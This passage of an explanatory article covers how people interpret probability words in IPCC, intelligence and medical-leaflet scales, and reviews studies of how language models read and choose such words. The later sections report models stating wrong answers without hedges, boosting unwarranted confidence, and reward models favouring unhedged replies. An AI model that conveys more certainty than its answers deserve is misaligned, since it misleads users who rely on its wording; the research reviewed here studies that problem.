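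Readers can easily confuse confidence and likelihood when the two appear together. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" combines high confidence with a low probability, and a hurried reader may remember only "high". US analysts therefore must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC usually gives one or the other. Its authors should assign a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they then need not state the confidence. A reader who doesn't know this rule can't tell that an IPCC "likely" also implies high or very high confidence. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remained unclear.

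Medicine has a comparable system called GRADE, which researchers use to rate the certainty of evidence about a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. *GRADE Guidelines 26* (Santesso et al., 2020) recommends wording for each level. The drug in these examples is invented.

| Certainty of the evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | The drug reduces headaches. |
| Moderate | The drug probably reduces headaches. |
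| Low | The drug may reduce headaches. |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of the drug on headaches. |

GRADE drops the hedge at its highest level of certainty, and the IPCC allows findings to be stated without one when the evidence is overwhelming. In GRADE's wording, "probably" describes how certain researchers are that a drug has an effect, not a patient's chance of benefiting. A drug that "probably reduces headaches" might help only one patient in fifty. The wording doesn't show this, so a patient could reasonably think the drug will probably work for her.

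### How readers interpret the official words

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, gave sentences from IPCC reports to 25 groups of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. In general, readers thought the sentences expressed probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Random mistakes alone would cause some of this. The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean at least 90%, so a reader can guess far too low but not far too high. In a 2009 American experiment by Budescu, Broomell and Por, people's interpretations varied with their political ideology and their views on climate change, which random mistakes wouldn't explain.

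The 2014 study also tested sentences that printed the official range next to the word. With the range, readers' interpretations were closer to the IPCC's, and readers distinguished better between the terms. Interpretations also became more alike across languages, which is useful because governments around the world translate IPCC reports.

Wintle and colleagues tested whether the placement of numerical ranges affects how people interpret probability terms. They gave 924 people statements that used the terms from the US intelligence directive. Some people saw the range in brackets after each term, some could move the mouse over the term to see it, some could click to open the full table, and some got no key. On average, 66% of interpretations agreed with the directive when the range was in the text, compared with 32% without a key. Neither the pop-up nor the clickable table substantially improved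 agreement. Mandel and Irwin (2021) also found better agreement with an official scale when people received numbers instead of words (*Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities*).

The distortion is larger in the tests of side-effect terms. In the statin study, people who saw the word "common" gave an average estimate of 34.2%, while those who saw a number instead gave 8.1%, which is within the official range. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% with the word and 2.1% with a number. Even 2.1% is 21 times the official maximum of 0.1%. People find very small probabilities hard to judge in any format, and a few high answers may have raised the average, as with "impossible".

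*Risk communication in clinical trials* reports the reverse test, in which people saw a frequency and chose the European term for it. For a side effect that affects 1 in 200 people, 45% chose "common" and only 29% chose the official term, "uncommon". For 1 in 4,000, 34% chose "uncommon" and 24% the official "rare". People did better at the ends of the scale, though even for 1 in 5, only 56% chose "very common". Patients therefore seem to use each word for smaller risks than regulators do, yet imagine much larger risks when they read the word in a leaflet. One explanation for this apparent contradiction over "common" is that people who know the figure is 1 in 200 can call it common for a side effect, while people who see only the word have no reason to think of a figure that small.

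The misunderstanding can affect what patients do. In the meta-analysis *Words or numbers?*, which combined seven comparisons with 532 observations, side-effect information influenced decisions about taking a drug more when it was given in words than in numbers. The decisions were hypothetical, so the analysis can't show how many patients stop taking a medicine because a leaflet calls its side effects "common".

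Even a patient who reads "common" exactly as regulators intend may overestimate how often the drug causes a side effect. Under the European Commission's guideline, companies are asked to report how many people on the drug had the problem, without subtracting those who would have had it anyway. If 6% of people taking a drug get headaches and so do 5% of those taking a placebo, headache is a "common" side effect, though the drug causes only about one extra case per 100 people.

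### How much do numbers help?

Critics of fixed scales doubt that an organisation can change the meaning of an ordinary word by publishing a definition. *What do we know about communicating risk?*, a 2008 review, questions the assumption that words and numbers can have a fixed relationship. The experiments give the critics considerable support. Readers of a leaflet interpret "common" in their own way, and a table they have to click on does little to change what they understand by "very unlikely".

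How much numbers in the text reduce misinterpretation depends on the test, although the usual reply is that they prevent most of it. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, adding numbers in brackets halved the share of interpretations that conflicted with the official range, from 68% to 34%. In the statin study, replacing the word with a number brought the average estimate for "common" into the official range and removed almost 90% of the overestimate for "rare". Because those patients did not see the word, their results do not show what happens when a reader sees the word and the number together.

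The evidence on combining words and numbers in leaflets is less encouraging. *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect expectations?* surveyed 1,003 people in England about descriptions that pair each word with a frequency. 45% thought they would be likely or very likely to get a "common" side effect, which affects at most 1 in 10 people. For "uncommon" the figure was 8.1%. Participants answered in words, and some may have meant less by "likely" than others, but it would be odd to call a 10% risk likely. *Words or numbers?* also found tentative evidence that adding a word to a number weakens the number's effect. This comes from one study and an unplanned analysis, so the researchers advise caution.

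The form of the number matters too. In a draft leaflet template, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) asks companies to give both words and numbers where they can, as in "Common: may affect up to 1 in 10 people". The EMA rejects the more exact "affects more than 1 in 100 but less than 1 in 10" because patients in user tests did not understand it well. The simpler version leaves out the lower limit, so a side effect that 2% of people get sounds as if it might affect 10%. People reading an intelligence report seem to cope with a range such as "05–20%", perhaps because two percentages are easier to compare than two fractions.

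Another remedy is to choose official ranges that match ordinary usage. The UK government says that it based its yardstick on academic research and tried to match an average reader's understanding. Defence Intelligence's *Communicating Probability* explains the yardstick to the public because the agency uses it in the assessments of the war in Ukraine that it posts on Twitter. Kucharski's quiz allows a rough check of how well the ranges match ordinary usage. The averages for "likely" (73%) and "highly likely" (85%) fall within the yardstick's ranges, but "unlikely" averaged 19%, below its range of 25–35%, and "realistic possibility" averaged 57%, above its range of 40–50%. Answers for "realistic possibility" were also too scattered for any narrow range to suit most readers.

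The UK government keeps numbers out of its judgements because readers might think the numbers are more precise than the evidence, which is rarely quantitative. A range in brackets avoids this problem, as "between 60% and 80%" did for the temperature forecaster. "Likely (55–75%)" is exactly as precise as the yardstick's definition of "likely", and readers can understand it without knowing that the yardstick exists. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a probability range without the word when authors have enough information to give one.

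### When the reader has no key

Chatbots usually don't show users a scale that defines words like "likely," so readers decide for themselves what the words mean. The experiments on reports and leaflets suggest that adding a link to a scale would not help much. The EMA's template tells companies not to explain all the frequency terms before the list of side effects, because explanations placed there misled patients in user tests. Of these methods, only putting a number next to the word has clearly brought readers closer to the intended meaning, though none of these experiments involved a conversation with an AI.

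A chatbot also answers questions from many fields, which define probability words differently. If it repeats from a leaflet that nausea is a "common" side effect but leaves out "up to 1 in 10 people", it doesn't tell the reader what the regulator means by "common". Similarly, a reader who has just asked about an intelligence report may misunderstand "likely" when the chatbot summarises an IPCC finding.

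Giving the model a scale does not solve this unless the reader also sees the numbers. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief asked ChatGPT to use the proposed four-step scale to judge whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a peace deal. It answered "Possible (30–50%)". Without the numbers, the answer would have been just "Possible", the one word that Kent thought should never stand for odds. The analysts in the 1964 survey could not agree on what it meant.

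## Do language models use probability words as people do?

Large language models now assign most probability words roughly the same numbers as people do. But a model can still describe a wrong answer as "very likely", because choosing the right phrase also requires a good estimate of the probability.

Assistants handle probability words in three tasks. The first is turning a phrase into a number, as when a user pastes in a doctor's letter that calls a complication "unlikely" and asks what the odds are. The second is turning a number into a phrase, as when the assistant has to describe a 30% forecast in words. The third is using a phrase in its own answer, such as "The Corinth Canal very likely opened in 1893." In the first two tasks the assistant is given the phrase or the number, but in the third it has to judge the probability and choose the phrase itself.

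### Reading a phrase as a number

Early language models were poor at matching probability words to probabilities. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) tested whether models preferred a sentence with a fitting probability phrase to one whose phrase expressed a probability at least 40 percentage points off. For example, after "A man in a white shirt taking a picture", a model should prefer "It is certain that a man takes a picture" to "It is unlikely that a man takes a picture". GPT-2 preferred the right sentence 46% of the time and RoBERTa 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Two human researchers averaged about 90%.

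Petridis and colleagues gave 19 newer models much the same survey that psychologists give people. They asked each model to assign a whole number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 words and phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", and repeated each question ten times. The prompt explained what 0, 50 and 100 meant, because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. The researchers compared the results with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had pooled.

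On average, the models put the words in the same order as people and gave nearly the same numbers to "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but they tended to give the other words higher numbers than people did. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, compared with 85 for people, a difference of roughly 5 points per word. This bias is small compared with the disagreement among people, whose answers for "likely" had a standard deviation of about 10 points in Kucharski's quiz.

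The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models' average is close to the higher of the two meanings people commonly give the word. Answers also varied more from model to model for "possible" than for any other word.

In the study by Petridis and colleagues, the models rated negative expressions such as "unlikely" and "improbable" higher than people do, but they also rated "likely" and "probable" higher. The increase was larger for the negative words by an average of 2.1 points (median 0.9), a difference that was at best borderline statistically significant. It was no longer significant when the models also had to explain their answers. The abstract reports a systematic upward bias for negative expressions, but the body of the paper calls the difference "suggestive rather than established".

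Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent across attempts, but made the models differ more from each other. It also caused some strange errors. In several attempts, the model gpt-oss-20b judged how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing, and in one of them it gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%. For "possible", several of the strongest models became less consistent, perhaps because they settled on different meanings in different attempts. The required format put the number before the reason, so a model that filled it in in order would have given its number before writing any explanation. The experiment therefore can't show that reasoning about a word changes how a model interprets it.

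### Reading what someone else believes

In real text, probability words describe claims, and a model may have its own view of how likely a claim is. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether models could set that view aside when interpreting these words. They wrote sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked for the probability from Maria's perspective. A reader could not know how many pets Maria's boss has, so the answer had to come from the word "likely".

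For a human baseline, 94 people each judged 28 such sentences, covering 14 phrases twice. They answered in steps of five percentage points. Each answer's score was the share of human answers for that phrase that matched it exactly. Individual people scored 17.6% on average, and seven of the ten models did significantly better. The best, Gemini, scored 25.4%. People disagree so much that always giving the most common answer would score only 27.6%. Because common answers score higher and most models' answers varied less than people's, the models' higher scores don't mean that they understand the words better than people do.

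The researchers then repeated the test with claims that most people and models could check from memory. Half were true, such as "the nearest planet to the sun is Mercury", and half were false, such as the same sentence with Mars. Maria's "likely" should mean the same in both cases, but across the six best models, the average answer was 7 points lower when the claim was false. The difference was much smaller for people. On another 400 statements about school science, nine of the ten models showed a gap of about 6 to 17 points.

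The gap was especially large for "possible", at 49.5 points. A model may switch between the word's two common meanings depending on whether it rates the claim as true.

This bias could distort summaries. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two similar passages. In the first, scientists believed it was "probable" that human activity was the main driver of climate change. In the second, they believed it was "probable" that early vaccination increased the chances of autism. The first headline began "Scientists Conclude", and the second began "Study Suggests Possible Link". The headlines were supposed to describe what the scientists believed, and the scientists were equally confident in both passages, although an editor might have good reasons to be cautious about the vaccination claim, which is false.

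These experiments used models available in spring 2024. Petridis and colleagues tested newer models but showed them probability words without speakers or claims, so their results don't show whether the bias has since disappeared.

### Choosing a phrase for a number

A model might interpret probability phrases well but choose them badly, so Petridis and colleagues tested both. They gave each model a number and asked for a matching phrase, then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. If a model turned 43% into "about even" and then interpreted "about even" as 50%, its error would be 7 points. Each model did this 150 times.

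A model that uses only a few phrases has to round, so some error is unavoidable. If it divides a 100-point scale into k equal intervals and always returns the midpoint of the right one, its error is at most 50/k points and averages 25/k. A model with 15 possible answers therefore averages at least about 1.7 points of error. A model that always answered 50 would average 25.

| Model | Different numbers returned | Lowest possible error | Actual average error |
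|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, though the test included only a few models per family. Four small models did worse than always answering 50. But only Mistral-7B's results were clearly compatible with chance, because randomly shuffling its answers gave an error at least as low about 10% of the time.

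A low error shows that a model is consistent with itself, but not that it uses probability words as people do. A model that wrote "likely" for 20% and then read "likely" as 20% would make no error, but it would mislead almost everyone.

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) compared the phrases models chose with the numbers those phrases were supposed to describe. They gave nine models lists of 100 probability estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and said that the lists came from another prediction system. The topics included floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". Intelligence agencies similarly rate likelihood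 and confidence separately.

The main score measures how often the stronger phrase went with the higher number when a model chose different phrases for different cases. The researchers call this calibration, but it is closer to discrimination, because it depends on the order of the phrases and not on what they mean to readers. The researchers also lowered the scores of models that left some phrases unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood and always chose the same phrase for the same input. The other models scored between 0.18 and 0.78.

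For certainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and no other model did better. The low scores may partly reflect how the researchers defined certainty. They used a parameter of the distribution that behaves like a sample size, but the spread of the estimates also depends on how close they are to 0% or 100%. With the parameter at 50, estimates centred on 45% have a standard deviation of about 7 points, while those centred on 5% have one of about 3.5. A model that judged certainty from the spread would rank the 5% prediction as more certain and lose points. When the researchers used the variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

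Because of the penalty for unused phrases, a model that used only three of the seven would lose 44% of its score, however well it ordered them. But even the least certain predictions in the test had a standard deviation of only about 7 points, so a careful writer might never call one "completely uncertain". The models' preference for moderate phrases could therefore be partly reasonable, although a score of 0.57 leaves plenty of room for improvement. GPT-5.4 still ranked first without the penalty.

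The researchers also gave the models the exact likelihood and certainty values instead of having them work these out from the list. This didn't improve the scores, which suggests that the models' difficulty is in choosing the words. For certainty, however, the exact value was the sample-size parameter, and it isn't obvious whether a value such as 350 should be called "somewhat certain" or "highly certain".

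All nine models tended to choose phrases that overstated likelihood, judged by published expert ranges for those phrases. GPT-5.4 overstated it by only 1 point on average, and its phrases were typically 8 points from the number it had to describe. For seven of the other eight models, the typical distance was between 24 and 41 points.

This is the opposite of the error that Petridis and colleagues warn about. They reason that if a model takes "unlikely" to mean a higher probability than people do, it will use the word for events that are more probable than readers think. That would follow if models used the same scale for writing as for reading. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because they tested mostly different models against different human standards. But they show that a bias in reading is not enough to predict a bias in writing.

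### What a phrase says about the answer

Duan and colleagues looked at phrases in models' own answers. They started with their table of human values for 115 epistemic markers, and prompted models to include such markers while answering questions. To score an answer with several markers, they subtracted each marker's value from 1 and took the average:

uncertainty = (1/N) Σ (1 − cᵢ),

where N is the number of markers and cᵢ is the value of each one. For example, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 answered a medical exam question by saying it was "fairly confident" that a patient had one condition, which was "most likely" caused by autoimmune destruction of stomach cells. The human values are 0.76 and 0.85, so the uncertainty is (0.24 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.195, which means the answer expresses about 81% confidence.

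The answer was wrong, and the cause it gave wasn't among the four options. When the researchers sampled five answers without asking for markers, they got three different causes. Markers are also hard to score. Here, the exam question asked for the "most likely" cause, so the model may have been repeating the question's wording rather than expressing confidence in its answer.

The human values separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of models and question sets. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, so wrong answers tended to sound more confident than right ones.

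The researchers then replaced the human values with ones fitted to each model's record, using a method called VOCAL. It takes answers already graded right or wrong and adjusts the markers' values so that right answers get higher average confidence. If "likely" appeared alone in ten answers and six were correct, its best value would be 0.6. The method also pulls the values of similar markers together, so that evidence about common markers helps set the values of rare ones. It measures similarity by overlapping sequences of three units. If the units are letters, "likely" and "unlikely" count as similar even though they mean opposite things.

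The fitted values improved discrimination, raising GPT-4o's AUROC on the maths problems from 0.41 to about 0.6. In six other comparisons, the AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.72. Values fitted to one model also worked reasonably well on others for the same science questions, so they reflected a real pattern, although many of the individual values are hard to believe.

| Marker | People | GPT-4o, science | GPT-3.5-Turbo, science | GPT-3.5-Turbo, medicine |
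|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 | – |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 | – | 1.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Not completely confident | – | – | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The paper's title, *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, fits the value of 0.355 for "very likely" in GPT-4o's science answers. Seven other expressions, including "because" and "can", have the same value. This suggests that the method had few examples of each and could not estimate them separately. Duan and colleagues also write that models often attach much less uncertainty to "possible" than people do, but their three tables of fitted values don't include the word.

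VOCAL measures how often answers with a marker are correct, so even a reliable value of 0.355 for "very likely" would not show whether GPT-4o uses the phrase differently from people or is overconfident. If a weather forecaster said that rain was "very likely" on ten days and it rained on four, most people would conclude that she was overconfident, not that she thought "very likely" meant 40%.

### Why knowing the words is not enough

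People can fairly safely take a strong model's "likely" at face value when the assistant is passing on a probability that someone else has estimated, but the vocabulary tests don't show that they can always do so. If a forecast gives a 70% chance of rain and the model chooses "likely", it mostly has to match how people use the word.

A model can use probability words as people do and still misstate how likely its own answers are to be right. Suppose a model gets six of ten dates right and writes "very likely" next to all ten. It could read "very likely" as 85%, as people do, and pass the round-trip test perfectly. But its answers would still sound about 25 percentage points too certain, and the phrase would not help anyone find the four mistakes. To be useful, the phrase has to depend on a good estimate of whether each answer is right. Vocabulary tests don't measure that estimate, or whether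 the model's wording follows its internal confidence.

Conversely, a model could write "likely" next to every correct date and "very likely" next to every wrong one. Ordinary readers would trust the wrong dates more, but someone who had checked enough of the model's answers could use the phrases to identify every mistake. VOCAL relies on patterns like this, so its values can predict errors without showing what the words mean.

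Users would find a fitted table difficult to apply because the same phrase can need different values in different subjects. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the table would have to list "not completely confident" at 76% for school science and below 1% for medicine.

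## When do models hedge, and when do they just assert?

People rarely ask an assistant how sure it is, so they usually see only the confidence its default wording conveys. Models mostly answer in plain statements, whether the answer is right or wrong. They hedge wrong answers more often than right ones, but the difference is too small for a reader to rely on. The best-supported explanation for the lack of hedging is that models learn from human preferences during one stage of training, and people slightly prefer answers without hedges.

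### Wording that nobody asked for

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, in May 2026. Each of its 142 factual questions had two versions, one complete and one missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The sensible reply to the second version is to ask which chief the user means.

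When a question was incomplete, the models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer 34% of the time. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% of answers to complete questions. Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained a hedge only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones (27% versus 22%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed.

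The models attempted 1,169 answers to the two versions combined. The paper's percentages imply these counts:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 72 | 128 | 64% |
| Not hedged | 579 | 390 | 40% |
| All answers | 651 | 518 | 44% |

Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The wording had an AUROC of 0.56 for telling right answers from wrong ones, not far above chance. A hedge was a useful warning, but its absence was little reassurance, because 40% of the answers without one were wrong, compared with 44% of all answers. A reader who ignored every hedged answer would also lose 72 right answers.

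The 75.3% figure depends on how the raters classified the wording. They labeled answers "hedged" for phrases such as "I think" and "might", "assertive" for words such as "definitely", and "qualified" for everything in between. "Qualified" covered both plain statements and answers with "likely" or "generally", which many readers would consider hedged. The share of wrong answers with no sign of doubt must therefore be somewhat lower than 75.3%.

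The two raters also disagreed a lot at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They reread the definitions, scored the wording again and then agreed on all 359 answers that both had rated. This shows that they had settled on the same rule, but not that the rule matches what readers take as doubt. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and the request for concision may have led them to leave out hedges.

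Fourteen of the questions mistakenly referred to multiple-choice options that the prompt didn't include, so even the "complete" version was impossible to answer properly. The five models declined only 9 of these 70 prompts, and 92% of the answers they gave were wrong.

The same models often gave safety warnings, which are a different kind of caution. When Sadi and colleagues asked them 50 safety questions, such as why you should never mix bleach and ammonia, 91% of the answers included a warning. This rose to 99% when the user claimed to be a patient. These warnings depend on the topic, so a user could see a lot of cautious language and still get no warning about a bad guess.

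### What earlier models did

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models in the second half of 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of LLaMA-2, on 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any epistemic marker, meaning a phrase that expresses certainty or uncertainty. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 16%, and asking the models to express their certainty raised it to about 65%.

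The models could therefore produce markers on request, but they used them badly. Averaged over all the prompts except the ordinary one, 20% of answers contained boosters, such as "I'm certain", and 14% contained hedges. Many others contained phrases that fell between the two, which people in a later experiment interpreted in very different ways. Answers with boosters were right only 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with hedges and 25% for random guessing.

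About 17% of the answers in the 2026 study contained a hedge. The two studies are hard to compare, so this may not mean that models have become more open about uncertainty since 2023. The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter, which leaves little room for a hedge, and the researchers also defined hedging differently.

### How users responded to the wording

Zhou and colleagues then tested how people respond to these phrases. Participants played a game in which a fictional AI called Marvin answered questions about obscure capital cities, and they could rely on its answer or look up the capital later. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I think it's...".

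Participants relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when it used a booster, nearly 90% of the time when it made a plain statement, and about 10% of the time when it used a hedge. So people interpret an unhedged statement from an AI as a confident one, and a model can mislead them just by leaving out "I think".

Three more groups of 25 people played 50 rounds each, saw Marvin's full answers and got feedback after every decision. They earned one point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored zero for looking the answer up. One group, for whom Marvin used boosters for right answers and hedges for wrong ones throughout, made the right decision 97% of the time.

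For the second group, Marvin used boosters for five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants made the right decision 76% of the time while the wording was misleading and 86% afterwards. For the third group, Marvin instead hedged five right answers. Participants scored only 66% at first but reached 98% once the wording was accurate, so unwarranted confidence hurt later decisions more than unwarranted doubt did.

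The second group relied on 81% of the answers with boosters, though only 66% of them were right. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but the participants couldn't tell which answers were wrong. Relying on every answer with a booster would have earned them an average of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points, while looking everything up would have earned nothing, so their losses came from Marvin's wording rather than a foolish strategy. The percentages are rough because the groups were small and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who weren't trying.

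### Do people hedge more than models?

People hedge more than models do, at least when they are trying to persuade someone. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had quiz takers chat with a persuader who argued for either the right or the wrong answer. The persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3 or a person who could earn a bonus. People used hedging words about 40% more often than the models did, relative to the length of their messages.

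The models used more maximizers, the linguistic term for words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally". The results for other boosters were inconsistent, partly because the researchers' list included "so", "right" and "well", which have many other uses. The maximizer list did not include "definitely", which appears repeatedly in the sample chats with Claude, so the count may understate how emphatic the models were.

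Message length complicates the comparison. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people wrote 14, so at these rates a chat with Claude contained more than three times as many hedges, but with more confident claims between them.

These counts measure how each side argued, not how well it expressed uncertainty. Liu and colleagues told the models to persuade, banned them from using disclaimers and gave them the correct answers to the trivia questions. The human persuaders also had the correct answers but hedged more. Some human hedging must therefore be politeness or habit, so a model that hedged as often as people do would not necessarily be better calibrated.

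### Subject, format and model

Sadi and colleagues found that models got 57% of specialist questions wrong, compared with 34% of general ones, and the gap was at least 21 percentage points for every model. This comparison measures only errors, so it doesn't show whether models are more careful in specialist fields. The specialist questions may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to their subject, because more than half came from TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit common misconceptions.

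The format of a request for moral advice strongly affects whether a model commits to a view. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the prompt asked for a verdict, the models almost always gave one. They withheld it in 0.2% of cases when they had to explain themselves first, and in 2% when the instructions were in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. When the prompt contained only the dilemma, they withheld a verdict in 21% of cases. That figure is approximate because a second model sorted these free-form replies into categories whose boundaries human annotators often disagreed about.

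The wording of the explanations changed much less. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva subtracted the number of hedging markers, such as "perhaps", from the number of confident ones, such as "clearly", and divided by the length of the text. Retelling the dilemma in the third person caused the largest change, making the explanations more confident by 0.08 markers per 100 words. No reader would notice this difference of about one marker every 1,200 words. A test that limits answers to a letter or a verdict can therefore miss much of the caution that users would see in an open conversation.

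Models also differ in how often they hedge wrong answers. In the 2026 study, the share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Gemma 4 31B hedged its mistakes about twice as often as the older Gemma 3 27B, which left 81% unhedged. One pair of models can't establish a trend, and more hedging is not always better, since some recent models hedge too much.

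Both studies of default wording were in English. Zhou and colleagues note that hedging varies between languages and cultures, so their percentages may not apply elsewhere. Neither study tested the leading commercial models of 2026.

### Copying confident text

One proposed reason that models assert things they don't know is the text they learn from. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a collection of documents. Encyclopedias and textbooks mostly state facts without hedges, because their authors checked them first. A model can learn this style from millions of sentences, but a particular date may appear in its training text only once or twice. When someone asks for that date, the model can give one without hedging even if it hasn't learned the correct one.

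Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would lead to some false statements even if every training document were correct. They asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, and none produced the right title or year. A model can learn what dissertation titles generally look like, but it can't work out a particular person's title from that pattern.

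Imitating confident text could explain why models make plain statements by default, but it does not explain why they use more boosters than hedges when a prompt asks for markers. Zhou and colleagues gave the same prompts to base models, which had been through only the first stage of training, and these produced more hedges than boosters. If imitation were the whole explanation, base models should have favored boosters most strongly.

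### Raters and reward models

The preference reversed later in training, during a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this stage, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedges, the reward model can learn to give hedged answers low scores, and the assistant can learn to avoid hedging.

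Zhou and colleagues compared three related OpenAI models: a base model, one further trained on example answers, and one trained with RLHF. The first two used more hedges than boosters (expressions of certainty), while the third used more boosters than hedges. The LLaMA-2 chat models, which had both kinds of further training, also used more boosters than hedges, unlike their base versions.

The researchers also tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They had it score replies to 183 questions about capital cities, using about 30 different phrasings.

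| Wording of the reply | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| Booster | 0.82 |
| Hedge | −1.86 |

An assistant trained to maximize these scores would learn to leave out both hedges and boosters, and to use a booster if a prompt required one or the other. The scores are therefore consistent with how models answer ordinary prompts plainly and favor boosters when someone asks for their confidence.

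The human choices used to train such reward models show a much weaker preference, with a slight bias against hedges and none in favour of boosters. In four datasets of compared answers, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, while boosters appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with boosters.

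A reward model may exaggerate such a bias. Under the usual reward-model formula, a score difference of d means that raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d). The average scores for plain statements and hedges differ by 5.89, which implies a 99.7% preference for the plain statement. No preference in the human data is nearly that strong. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because the test used short replies about capitals, while the datasets contained longer texts on many subjects.

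The bias in the human choices may partly reflect content, since raters might reject a hedged answer because it is vaguer or wrong rather than because it contains "I think". A better experiment would show raters the same answer with and without the hedge. The reward-model test comes closer to this because it varied the wording while asking the same kind of question. Of the proposed causes, this one has the most direct experimental support, though the evidence comes from 2023 models and a single reward model.

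### Scoring that pays for guesses

Kalai and colleagues propose that another cause is training and evaluation that reward guessing. Most tests for models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score and never lowers it.

Suppose a test instead deducts c points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to score

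p − c(1 − p)

by answering, and zero by saying "I don't know". If c is zero, the expected score is p, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. If c is greater than zero, answering pays only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). To set that threshold at a chosen confidence t, the test should deduct t / (1 − t) points, because c / (1 + c) then equals t. The table shows what this means for a model that is 60% sure of a date.

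| Answer only if confidence is above | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

The game with Marvin used the 50% rule, so relying on answers that were right 66% of the time was a good strategy. However, the penalty discourages guesses only as far as the model's internal confidence is accurate. A model with 95% confidence in a wrong date will still give that date under every penalty in the table.

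The argument is better at explaining why a model answers at all than why the answer sounds certain. A test that counts only right answers gives the same point for "I think it opened in 1893" as for "It opened in 1893", so hedging doesn't affect the score. A slight preference among raters for answers without hedges could therefore be enough to remove them. Penalizing wrong answers would not bring hedges back unless the score also depended on the model's stated confidence, as it does in some newer training methods.

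The mathematics shows what a model that maximized its test score would do, but not that test scores made today's models guess. The behaviour that Sadi and colleagues observed fits the argument only in part, because the models guessed on about two-thirds of the incomplete questions and a model trained purely to collect points would have guessed on all of them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a peer-reviewed version of the same argument. According to the code notes, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, its experiments gave four leading models 4,326 factual questions with different instructions about when to abstain. Such experiments can test whether a finished model adjusts to the rules it is given, but showing that scoring causes the guessing would require training otherwise identical models under different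 scoring rules and comparing them.

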